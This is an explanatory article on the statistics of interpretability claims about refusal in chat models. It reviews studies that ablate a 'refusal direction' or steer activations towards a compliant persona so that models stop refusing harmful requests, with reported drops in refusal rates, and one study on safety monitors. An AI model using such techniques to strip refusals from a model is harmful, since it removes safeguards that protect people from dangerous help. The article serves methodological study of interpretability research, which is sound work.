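# How many prompts support a general claim about refusal mechanisms in language models

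## What does a general claim about refusal say?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. It refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, whether because of safety, capability, missing information or policy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, have looked for the parts of the model that produce refusals. They usually change the model's internal state while it processes a prompt and check whether the change removes a refusal or causes one.

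Every such experiment uses particular prompts, sometimes one and sometimes a few hundred, but the conclusion is often broader, such as "this component controls refusal". The number of prompts needed to support this claim depends on what its author means by it. A single prompt is enough on one reading, but on another, several hundred are too few if they all resemble one another.

### From a prompt to a measured effect

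A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the lists at that token and earlier tokens, then adds it to that token's list. The values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

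In an invented example, a chat model declines to answer "What did I eat for breakfast?" because it lacks that information, but it answers "What do Danes eat for breakfast?" Its refusals start with "I" and its answers with "They", so a simple refusal score is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "They". The score is 4 on the first question and −3 on the second.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see how the output changes. The researcher runs the model on the refused question and stores the activation at, for example, layer 12 and the last token. She then runs the model on the question about Danes, replaces the activation at the same layer and token with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the score rises from −3 to 2, the patch has an effect of 5 out of a possible 7, and the model begins to refuse a question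 it would have answered.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such a result concerns the difference between the two prompts. The breakfast questions differ in whether the model can answer them and in whether they mention the user. An activation that encodes only "this is about the user" might produce the same 5.

In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and sees what behaviour disappears. She can also ablate a direction. An activation made of thousands of numbers is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. One way to find a candidate direction is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation over a set of answered prompts from the average over a set of refused prompts.

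Activations with two numbers instead of thousands are enough to show the arithmetic. If activations average (3, 1) for questions like the refused one and (1, 1) for questions like the answered one, the difference is (2, 0), and the refusal direction runs along the first axis. Ablating that direction turns an activation of (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Adding the difference to an answered question's activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), which is closer to the refused group. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied both operations to 13 open chat models.

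### Where the uncertainty lies

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) uses the standard definition of an individual treatment effect, which is a patient's outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so only one of these outcomes can be observed. Medical researchers therefore usually estimate an average effect over a population.

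This limit does not apply to a network, because the researcher can run the same prompt twice from the same weights, once with the patch and once without. She can therefore compute the effect exactly for a fixed prompt and a fixed counterpart, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, so the 5 in the breakfast example has no error bar.

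This holds for logits, with small reservations about hardware and software versions. It does not hold automatically for written replies, because chat models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

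Variance within a question arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It disappears if the researcher measures next-token probabilities directly. Arditi and colleagues instead made replies repeatable by always taking the most probable token. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes what the researcher measures. For example, a prompt that the model refuses six times in ten now counts as always refused. In one of his examples, the change triples the variance between questions.

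The variance between questions remains in every case, and for a given population only more prompts reduce its contribution. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a component's effect as a random variable whose value depends on which pair of prompts the researcher draws. The population-level effect is the average effect over the whole distribution of pairs, and a study's average is an estimate of it.

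### Which prompts the claim is about

The target population is all the prompts that a researcher's claim covers, and the tested prompts are a sample from it. Miller likewise treats benchmark questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results apply only to the distribution from which the prompts were drawn.

"Refusal" could name at least three populations. The narrowest is refusals of direct requests for harmful help. A wider one includes all safety refusals, including those of disguised requests, borderline advice and harmless prompts that the model mistakes for dangerous ones. The widest covers every form of non-compliance. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses this widest definition. It counts partial as well as complete refusals and sorts them into 16 categories, some for things a model should not do and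 others for things it cannot do, such as answer the breakfast question.

A large sample of harmful prompts is a poor guide to refusal in general. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and only 1% of the resulting refusals cited a lack of capability. A researcher who samples only from harm benchmarks will find almost no "cannot" refusals, however many prompts she adds.

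A researcher also has to decide whether to define the population by the prompt's topic or by the model's response. In the same data, models failed to comply with 95% of prompts about violent crimes but with only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Ablation cannot remove a refusal if the model already answers the request. For a claim about what produces refusals, the sensible population is therefore the prompts that the model being studied refuses, which differ between models.

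A definition of refusal also needs a way to recognise one. Arditi and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. A phrase list that works for one generation of models may therefore miss refusals by the next.

An average effect also depends on how the prompts are weighted. Li and colleagues drew 140 of their prompts from 14 categories of harm, 10 from each. Real users do not spread their requests so evenly, so a mean that weights the categories equally can differ from the mean over actual traffic, even when the effect on each prompt is measured exactly.

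### Existence, average and universal claims

Once the population is fixed, a researcher can still claim three quite different things about it.

An existence claim holds that a mechanism operates on at least one prompt. The breakfast pair would be enough to establish one. To refute it, a critic would have to rerun the same pair and fail to get the effect, or show that the effect had another source, such as general damage to the model. Finding no effect on a thousand other prompts would not refute it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting checklist that limits an existence proof to one system behaving in one way at one time. Expecting the behaviour to recur, or attributing a trait to the model, is already a general claim.

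An average claim is that the mechanism has a certain mean effect over the population, for instance that ablating a direction lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points. One contrary prompt does not refute it, but a representative sample whose confidence interval excludes 60 would be evidence against it. (A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.) An average also does not show how much the effect varies between prompts. The mean shift is one half if every prompt moves halfway towards an answer, but also if half the prompts flip completely and the rest do not move. In the second case the model may well have two mechanisms, neither of which the average describes.

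A universal claim is that the mechanism operates on all, or nearly all, of the population. One verified counterexample refutes the "all" version, and no sample short of the whole population can prove it. The "nearly all" version is more realistic, but it has no definite meaning until the researcher states how many exceptions it allows. If it allows 5%, a single exception is little evidence against it, and a critic needs a sample large enough to show that more than 5% of the population are exceptions.

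Ordinary scientific prose doesn't clearly distinguish these readings. Arditi and colleagues put a general statement in their title but, under limitations, describe the work as "more of an existence proof". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with what the methods could establish, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and they graded verbs such as "encodes" by their usual causal meaning, so the figure describes how the claims can be read, which may differ from what their authors meant. One recurring pattern was that a finding from a single distribution of prompts was stated as if it applied more widely.

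Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example. If changing an activation changes refusal, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for refusal on a given prompt if the refusal disappears without it. It is sufficient if supplying it makes the model refuse. Researchers test necessity by ablation, or by patching an activation from an answered prompt into a refused one. They test sufficiency by patching the other way, as in the breakfast example, or by adding the refusal direction to the activations.

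Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose a model refuses only when components A and B are both active, as in an AND gate. Removing either one stops the refusal, so both are necessary, but activating A alone on a prompt the model answers does not make it refuse. Now suppose either component is enough by itself, as in an OR gate. Activating A produces a refusal, but removing A when both are active changes nothing, because B still triggers the refusal. Real networks contain such redundancy. Researchers have found backup components that become active when the main ones are ablated, and in one study these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

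*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes that ablating components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. A null result therefore does not show that a component plays no part in refusal. Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention that shifts the output on average reveals one way of controlling the behaviour, and that other pathways may work equally well. They endorse testing in both directions as a practical step, but the outcome can still depend on whether the researcher replaces the removed activation with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt.

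Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Necessity concerns prompts that the model refuses, and sufficiency concerns prompts that it answers, so a hundred tests of one claim don't make the estimate for the other more precise. Each claim can also be an existence, average or universal claim. If a model still refuses one prompt after the direction is ablated, the direction is not necessary in the universal sense, but a 90% fall in refusals would amply support a claim about the average.

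### Five sample sizes

For these reasons, describing the size of a study's sample takes at least five numbers. The same numbers matter whether the study looks for a direction or a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour.

| Number | Question it bears on | Risk when it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction prompts, for computing a direction or circuit | How precisely do the data locate it? | It reflects quirks of a few prompts |
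| Selection prompts, for choosing among candidates | Which candidate works best? | A candidate wins by luck |
| Test prompts, for measuring the final effect | How large is the effect? | The confidence interval is wide |
| Kinds of refusal, each sharing a reason or topic | How far across the population does the effect reach? | The result holds for one kind only |
| Models | Does the effect occur in other networks? | One model's peculiarity passes for a general fact |

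Extra prompts in one row of the table do not make up for too few in another. A thousand test prompts will precisely measure the effect of a badly estimated direction, but they will not improve the estimate. A hundred requests for hate speech provide a hundred test prompts but cover only one kind of refusal. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for extraction, 32 of each for selection, and 100 test prompts for each intervention. Adding these counts together would not help answer any of the questions in the table.

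The number of models is the hardest count to interpret. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that nobody has clear principles for what makes a sample of language models representative. He notes that cognitive science long drew too many of its subjects from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability samples are also biased, because the work requires access to a model's internals. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed commercial systems cannot support interpretability work at all, so outside researchers sample only from models whose developers publish the weights.

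Two models can share a mechanism in different senses. Trott distinguishes sameness of function, position, timing in training, relations to other components, and geometry. He examined nine training runs at each of four small model sizes, looking for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focus on the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at similar points in training, but their positions in the network were less consistent. Similarly, finding a refusal direction in each of 13 models supports the claim that some direction serves the same function in every tested model, but it does not show that the direction is at the same depth in each or that the models compute it in the same way.

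## How many prompts have studies of refusal used?

Several later studies of refusal use the method, and sometimes the prompts, of Arditi and colleagues, so the design of that original study is a useful standard for comparing the others.

### The reference design

Arditi and colleagues began with one model, Llama-2 7B, and extended the work to 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed many candidate refusal directions, picked the best one and measured its effect, using different prompts at each step.

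The 128 harmful extraction prompts were a random sample from three public collections, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023. The 32 harmful selection prompts came from a fourth, HarmBench. The test used all 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, such as malware, fraud, privacy and expert advice. No prompt appeared in more than one set. Testing on a different harmful benchmark is stricter than holding back part of AdvBench, because the new benchmark has its own mix of topics and phrasing. The harmless prompts had no such check, since they all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

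The researchers also filtered prompts by the model's response. For each model, they listed the tokens that usually open its refusals, such as "I", and added up their probabilities. They dropped harmful prompts on which the total was below 50% and harmless prompts on which it was above 50%. According to their appendix, they filtered the validation and test data this way, yet they still report a test size of 100 prompts, which is all of JailbreakBench. Such a filter suits a claim about what produces refusals, but it narrows the population by removing prompts that the model responds to unexpectedly.

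Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction. For Llama-3 8B, the researchers compared more than a hundred candidates on 32 prompts per class. Picking the best of so many on so few prompts favours candidates that scored well by chance, but this doesn't inflate the final measurement, which uses separate test prompts.

Some candidates passed only narrowly. One requirement was that adding the direction make refusal more likely than not on the average harmless selection prompt. The researchers measured this in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusal divided by the probability of no refusal, so zero means even odds. The chosen direction scored 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.126 in Llama-3 70B, or about a 53% chance of refusal. The researchers used 32 prompts and gave no error bar, so a reader cannot tell whether a fresh sample would have put the larger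 model's direction below zero.

In the final test, each reply was limited to 512 tokens and received two scores. The refusal score records whether a reply contains any of 12 stock refusal phrases. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, but the share rated safe fell only from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of replies were therefore rated safe without containing a refusal phrase. In one such reply, Llama-3 70B answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round.

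The charts of refusal and safety scores have error bars. The appendix discusses them under the heading of confidence intervals, but each bar shows one standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of replies with a given score and n is 100. The standard error is 5 percentage points when p is 50% and about 1 point when p is 1%. A range of one standard error on either side covers the true value in roughly 68% of repeated samples, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The bars reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, though a different set of 128 extraction prompts or 32 selection prompts could also have produced a different direction.

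### What the title leaves out

The paper's title refers to refusal in language models generally, but the abstract describes a direction whose removal stops a model from refusing harmful instructions. The sample fits the abstract better, because the refused prompts all came from collections of direct requests for harmful help. The study provides no evidence about refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a model declines to say what the user ate for breakfast.

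Under limitations, Arditi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones, and that their extraction method relies on heuristics. They do not mention the range of refused prompts, but they do say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. This problem comes partly from the sample. If every refused prompt is harmful and every answered prompt is harmless, the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, and adding more prompts of the same two types cannot separate them.

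Another appendix shows how much a result can depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, which the main test held fixed. On 159 HarmBench prompts, an intervention equivalent to ablation overcame refusal in Llama-2 7B 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with the model's default one. Across 12 system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. For Qwen 7B, the average was 76.7% and the standard deviation only 5.9 points. With 159 prompts, the rate for any one system prompt has a standard error of at most 4 points, so for Llama-2 7B the choice of system prompt mattered much more than chance variation in which requests were sampled.

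### Five later studies

Two studies examine whether models represent harm separately from refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

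The other three date from 2026. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, push a model's activations towards a compliant persona and measure how often it still refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, train each of three models in three ways and compare the resulting refusal circuits. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, mainly studies programs that screen requests for harm, but also reads harm and refusal directions from a model's activations.

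These six studies are not a random sample of the literature. The five later ones all cite Arditi and colleagues, and the list leaves out studies that used only one or a few prompts. In the table, "128 + 128" means 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

| Study | Extraction prompts | Selection prompts | Test prompts | Kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 + 128 | 32 + 32 | 100 + 100 | Direct harmful requests in ten categories; everyday instructions |
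| Yeo and colleagues | Same as test prompts | General settings tuned on the training set of Arditi and colleagues | 100 harmful from each of three benchmarks | Direct harmful requests; seven categories in a separate analysis |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 + 100 for a harm detector; not stated for steering | No separate set described | Not stated for steering | Direct and disguised harmful requests; harmless requests, some of them wrongly refused |
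| Zhong and Li | 450 + 450 | 50 harmful | 313 harmful, 50 harmless | Direct harmful requests; everyday questions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 256 pairs | Same 256 pairs | Same 256 pairs for circuits; 2,000, 420 and 250 for behaviour | Direct and disguised harmful requests; harmless requests that look harmful |
| Karne | 100 + 100 for a harm detector; half of the 647 requests for steering | Detector's layers chosen on its extraction prompts | 647 harmful, each in three wordings | Harmful requests, from indirect to blunt |

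Most of the studies state how many prompts they tested. The exception is the steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which adding a harmfulness direction made Llama-3 8B refuse 94% of harmless requests. They give neither an error bar nor the number of requests needed to calculate one. A 95% interval would run from about 84% to 98% with 50 requests, and from about 92% to 96% with 500.

The most common gap is the lack of separate prompts for selection. Yeo and colleagues deliberately measured effects on the same prompts they had used to derive their directions and features, because they were comparing ways of finding features rather than testing whether the features generalise. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 256 pairs to compute directions, pick the five most influential layers and measure the components inside them. In one comparison between categories of harm, Zhao and colleagues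 report the best refusal rate among all layers, which means they used the test prompts to choose the layer. Each of these practices can make an effect look larger than it would on new prompts. Karne avoided the problem in a steering experiment by fitting the direction on half the requests and testing it on the other half.

Even a stated number can be hard to trace. Nguyen and colleagues credit their 256 pairs to Arditi and colleagues, whose paper describes only 128 extraction and 32 selection prompts per class. The larger set may come from the code accompanying that paper.

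### When the relevant sample is smaller

A paper's main claim is sometimes based on a smaller sample than the largest one it reports. Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 disguised harmful requests, but only to measure how often it complied. Their findings about circuits come from the 256 pairs.

To check how well those pairs determine which components matter most, the researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times and ranked the components again each time. They measured the ranking's stability with a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The correlation was 0.93 for Gemma-2 9B after training on written-out reasoning about safety, 0.45 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, and 0.39 after training on preferred and rejected replies. In the last two cases, 256 pairs were too few to settle the order of the components, although the intervals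 for the top-ranked ones still excluded zero.

Karne's study uses 647 requests, but its main measure can depend on far fewer. That measure is how many times more often a monitor flags requests the model refuses than requests it answers. The model answered 340 of the requests in their indirect wording but only 12 in their bluntest, so the ratio for the bluntest wording depends on those 12. For one monitor, the ratio was 1.1 on the indirect wording (interval 1.0 to 1.3) and 1.7 on the bluntest (interval 1.0 to 5.0). Karne points out that the intervals for the bluntest wording are wide.

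Prompts can also share so much wording that their number is misleading. To find the compliant persona, Zhong and Li compared about 200 replies written under compliant instructions with about 200 written under evasive ones. They built each group from 8 instructions and 15 questions, so the replies are far from independent. Their control experiment used only one random direction. In Llama-3.1 8B, pushing towards the persona cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 brought the rate back to 85.9%, while removing the random direction there left it at 1.6%. The contrast is large, but testing several random directions would have shown how much the result varies between them.

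### Kinds of refusal and models

Studies that used more prompts did not use much more varied ones. AdvBench supplied prompts for four of the six studies and StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, for three, so adding up the rows of the table would count some prompts more than once. Zhao and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also used XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. These questions help researchers distinguish refusal from the harmfulness of a request. None of the prompt sets in the table targets refusals due to missing information or lack of capability.

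The harm detector built by Zhao and colleagues did poorly on a kind of harmful content that its examples lacked. It compares a prompt's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The version based on Qwen2 7B correctly classified only 21.5% of the sexual content in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. When the researchers added a small number of examples from that dataset (they mention 50 as a typical figure), accuracy rose to 94.1%. This experiment tested harm detection, not the cause of refusals, but both methods average activations over a set of examples, and the average depends on which kinds of examples the set includes.

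As studies of refusal have used more test prompts, they have covered fewer models. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 harmful prompts each. The later studies that state their totals used at least 300 harmful prompts, but none of the five examined more than three base models in its main experiments. They can measure an effect more precisely in each model, but they offer less evidence that it occurs in other models.

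### Claims and intervals

| Study | Models | Uncertainty reported | Wording of a main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 | One standard error, in charts | "refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace" |
| Yeo and colleagues | 2 | None beside the table of feature-suppression rates | "LLMs distinctly encode harm and refusal as separate feature sets" |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | None in text or tables | "LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately" |
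| Zhong and Li | 2 | None in text or tables | "a compliant persona gates refusal" |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3, each trained in three ways | 95% bootstrap intervals for behaviour rates | "training method, not just data, reshapes how refusal is computed internally" |
| Karne | 1, with the main results repeated on another | 95% bootstrap intervals | "safety monitors mostly catch what the model already refuses" |

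None of these phrases specifies a population of prompts on its own. The surrounding text usually names the models, and some studies add caveats later. Zhao and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, describe their work as an existence proof when discussing limitations, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title. Karne is more specific about the prompts, noting that every request was a single turn in English.

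The two studies from September 2026 both report 95% intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Zhong and Li's June 2026 study reports no intervals. Intervals may be becoming more common, but six hand-picked studies cannot establish a trend.

A missing interval matters less when the effect is large. The fall from 97.4% to 1.6% reported by Zhong and Li is far too large to be sampling error on 313 prompts. Some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B are closer together. The model refused 69.0% of the prompts before any intervention. When the persona was added and then removed, it refused 67.1% with removal at layer 20 and 75.7% with removal at layer 22. The rate stayed far lower with removal at layer 18 (28.1%) or layer 24 (38.3%). One standard error is about 2.6 points, so 67.1% is compatible with a full return to the starting rate. The rise to 75.7%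 is harder to judge without comparing the two conditions prompt by prompt.

An interval based on resampling prompts also doesn't account for scoring errors. Nguyen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Gemma model 250 harmless XSTest prompts and searched its replies for refusal phrases. They found refusals in 36.0% of replies, with an interval from 30.4% to 41.6%. When they used Llama Guard 3 as the scorer instead, the figure was 0.0%, far outside that interval. Llama Guard 3 is unsuitable for counting refusals because it detects harmful content, which refusals don't contain.

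A measurement can change between runs even with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice on the same 256 harmless prompts, with the same hardware, numerical precision and software version. On 18 prompts, or 7%, the model refused in one run and complied in the other. The researchers warn that this instability can also affect their estimates of what each component does.

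## What can one prompt or a handful of prompts establish?

Some of the most detailed work on refusal used far fewer prompts than the six studies compared above. One study traced a single refusal step by step, another built 32 prompts from one sentence, and a third used three prompts the researchers wrote themselves. In each study, changing something inside the model changed whether it refused. How far such a finding generalizes depends on how the researchers chose the prompts and how many they used. There is a simple formula for the effect of the number of prompts.

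### One refusal, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refused because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone.

The researchers first built a replacement model, which imitates Haiku using 30 million features that often match recognisable concepts. For this one prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced each other and the first word of the reply. Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so they worked backwards from that word.

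They found that features representing the danger of mixing the two chemicals activated "harmful request" features, which in turn activated features for refusing and then for saying "I". The refusal features and the features that mark a conversation with an assistant also inhibited features for warning the user.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time and recorded the reply, always taking the most probable token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives three results:

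| Suppressed features | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement and adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Does not refuse at once, but writes something closer to a public safety notice |
| Conversation with an assistant | Opens with a warning instead of a refusal |

The graph accounts for all three replies. This is better evidence than one switch from refusal to compliance, which general damage to the model could also cause. The researchers also fixed their feature labels before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to match the results. However, they set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their original values, which is a stronger change than removing them. The replies therefore show what the features can do under a strong intervention, which may be more than they normally contribute.

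These results come from one prompt, with one reply per experiment. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

The researchers also drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. The features formed several loose groups, which suggested to them that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. This evidence covers more prompts than the three suppression experiments in the table, which used only the bleach prompt, but it is less direct because it comes from graphs.

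The same paper examines a refusal caused by missing information. Haiku declines to say which sport "Michael Batkin" plays because the name is unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features are active by default and that "known answer" features switch them off. When they activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random. In the opposite test, activating "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to name the basketball player Michael Jordan's sport.

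The Batkin refusal and the bleach refusal start from different features, so two prompts are enough to show that refusals can arise in more than one way. They are not enough to estimate how common each way is.

### Six attention heads and one sentence

In 2023, Andy Arditi, later the first author of the single-direction paper, and his colleagues used activation patching on Llama-2 7B. Their 32 prompts all had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", with 16 ending in a dangerous object and 16 in a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Because only the object changed, any difference between two runs had to come from it. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

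When the researchers patched from dangerous prompts into harmless ones, they found an unexpected refusal signal at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn. Most of the signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. When the researchers patched those six during the pie request, the model offered to help but warned that it could not provide recipes with illegal ingredients. After they doubled the heads' contributions, the model refused outright to explain how to make a pie. They published six such refusals, including ones for a quilt and a poem, but no refusal rate.

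They also repeated the analysis with other sentence templates. Four heads appeared every time, so at least two of the original six depended on the wording. They pointed out that all the refusals they studied were triggered by dangerous objects and that other kinds of refusal might involve different mechanisms.

Arditi later described the opposite test in an online comment. On a harmful prompt, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and separately they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. He concluded that the heads appear to be sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because other pathways can also trigger it. This is the OR gate described earlier, and testing more harmless prompts would not have revealed it.

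### Three prompts near the border

Researchers who already have a refusal direction can investigate what activates it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee et al., 2025) does this in Gemma-2 2B with three prompts: a request for a strategy for hugging a person, a question about how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a question about how to get a client to pay for a service. The model answers all three, but the researchers wrote them to be close to the border between answering and refusing.

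For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the activation at layer 15 extended along the refusal direction. They then calculated the gradient of this measure, which shows how quickly it changes as each number at layer 5 changes. They looked for features at layer 5 that pointed the same way as the gradient and added some of them to the model's activations.

The features the researchers found fitted the prompts. Adding a "sexual content" feature made the model refuse the hugging request, an "infectious disease" feature made it refuse the bacterium request, and a "scam" feature made it refuse the payment request. The refusals also reflected the added feature. For example, with "infectious disease" added, the model mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. For the hugging prompt, the researchers also added randomly chosen features as a check, and these had a smaller effect on the refusal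 measure.

Lee and colleagues list the five top-ranked features for each prompt, and no feature appears in more than one list. Three prompts therefore produced 15 different features, with no sign that more prompts would stop adding new ones. The study shows replies for nine of the 15. The model refuses none of the study's prompts without intervention, and the researchers suspected that their method would work less well on prompts it does refuse, because the refusal measure would already be near its maximum. The results show what can make the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, which may differ from what causes ordinary refusals.

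The researchers warn that their results do not represent randomly selected prompts, but people who cite the study can easily leave such a warning out. Yeo and colleagues accurately describe the study in one sentence, as having traced features that causally activate the refusal direction. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that the evidence came from three prompts.

### What an unbroken run of successes rules out

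Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random from the target population, finds the effect on every one, and wants to know how often it might fail on the rest.

Let q be the share of the population on which the effect fails. Each random prompt shows the effect with probability 1 − q, so the probability that all n prompts show it is:

(1 − q)^n

A large q makes an unbroken run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

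(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the effect failed on 63% of the prompt population, three randomly chosen prompts would all show it about one time in 20, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. A higher failure rate would make three successes even less likely, so a researcher who sees three successes rules out failure rates above 63% at the 95% confidence level.

| Random prompts, all showing the effect | 95% upper bound on the share where it fails |
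|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

To find the number of prompts needed for a given bound, she solves the same equation for n and rounds up:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30 prompts. Halving it takes roughly twice as many prompts.

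One success supports only the claim that the effect works on at least 5% of the prompts in the population. To claim that a mechanism operates on "nearly all" refused prompts, with up to 5% exceptions, a researcher needs 59 random prompts without a failure. If even one prompt fails, this formula no longer applies, and the researcher needs a confidence interval for the failure rate.

The bound is a worst case rather than an estimate, since she would also see three successes out of three if the effect never failed. To use the formula, she has to decide beforehand what counts as a success, because some replies, such as the half-helpful one about the pie, could count either way.

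### Why hand-picked prompts do not earn the bound

The formula assumes that the researcher drew each prompt independently and at random, and that she reports every draw. Suppose a mechanism operates on 10% of a population. A researcher who tries random prompts until she finds three on which it operates will need 30 attempts on average. If she publishes only those three, a reader who applies the formula will conclude that the mechanism fails on at most 63% of the population, when it fails on 90%.

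The formula goes wrong because it assumes the researcher drew only three prompts, in which case the chance of three successes would have been one in a thousand. But she kept going until she had three successes, so she was certain to get them, however rare the mechanism was. They show that the mechanism exists but are almost no evidence of how common it is. The number of prompts she tried would have been far better evidence of that.

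In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues report a clear explanation for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. A mechanism may still be present in the other prompts without the method detecting it. The method struggles with long prompts, obscure names and disguised language, and with explaining why a model did not refuse, so the prompts without a clear explanation probably differ from the published ones in ways that matter for refusal. Even if the traceable quarter all shared one mechanism, it could be absent from the other three quarters, and further successes within the traceable quarter would not reduce that uncertainty.

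The three prompts used by Lee and colleagues have a different bias, because the model already almost refuses them. A small change is probably enough to make it refuse, so features that do this may have no visible effect on an ordinary question, such as one about train times. The 16 harmless objects in the Llama-2 experiments look less selectively chosen, but they all appear in the same sentence template. Even if the researchers had drawn the objects at random and seen the effect on all 16, the 17% bound would apply only to requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...".

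A researcher can also hand-pick the prompts on which she most expects her explanation to fail. If it holds on those prompts, the result can be more convincing than success on the same number of random prompts. How much more convincing depends on how well she judged which prompts were difficult, so there is no formula for it.

### In defence of small samples

A single prompt can refute a general claim. In one test, Llama-2 kept refusing after the researchers ablated six heads, which shows that those heads are not always necessary for refusal.

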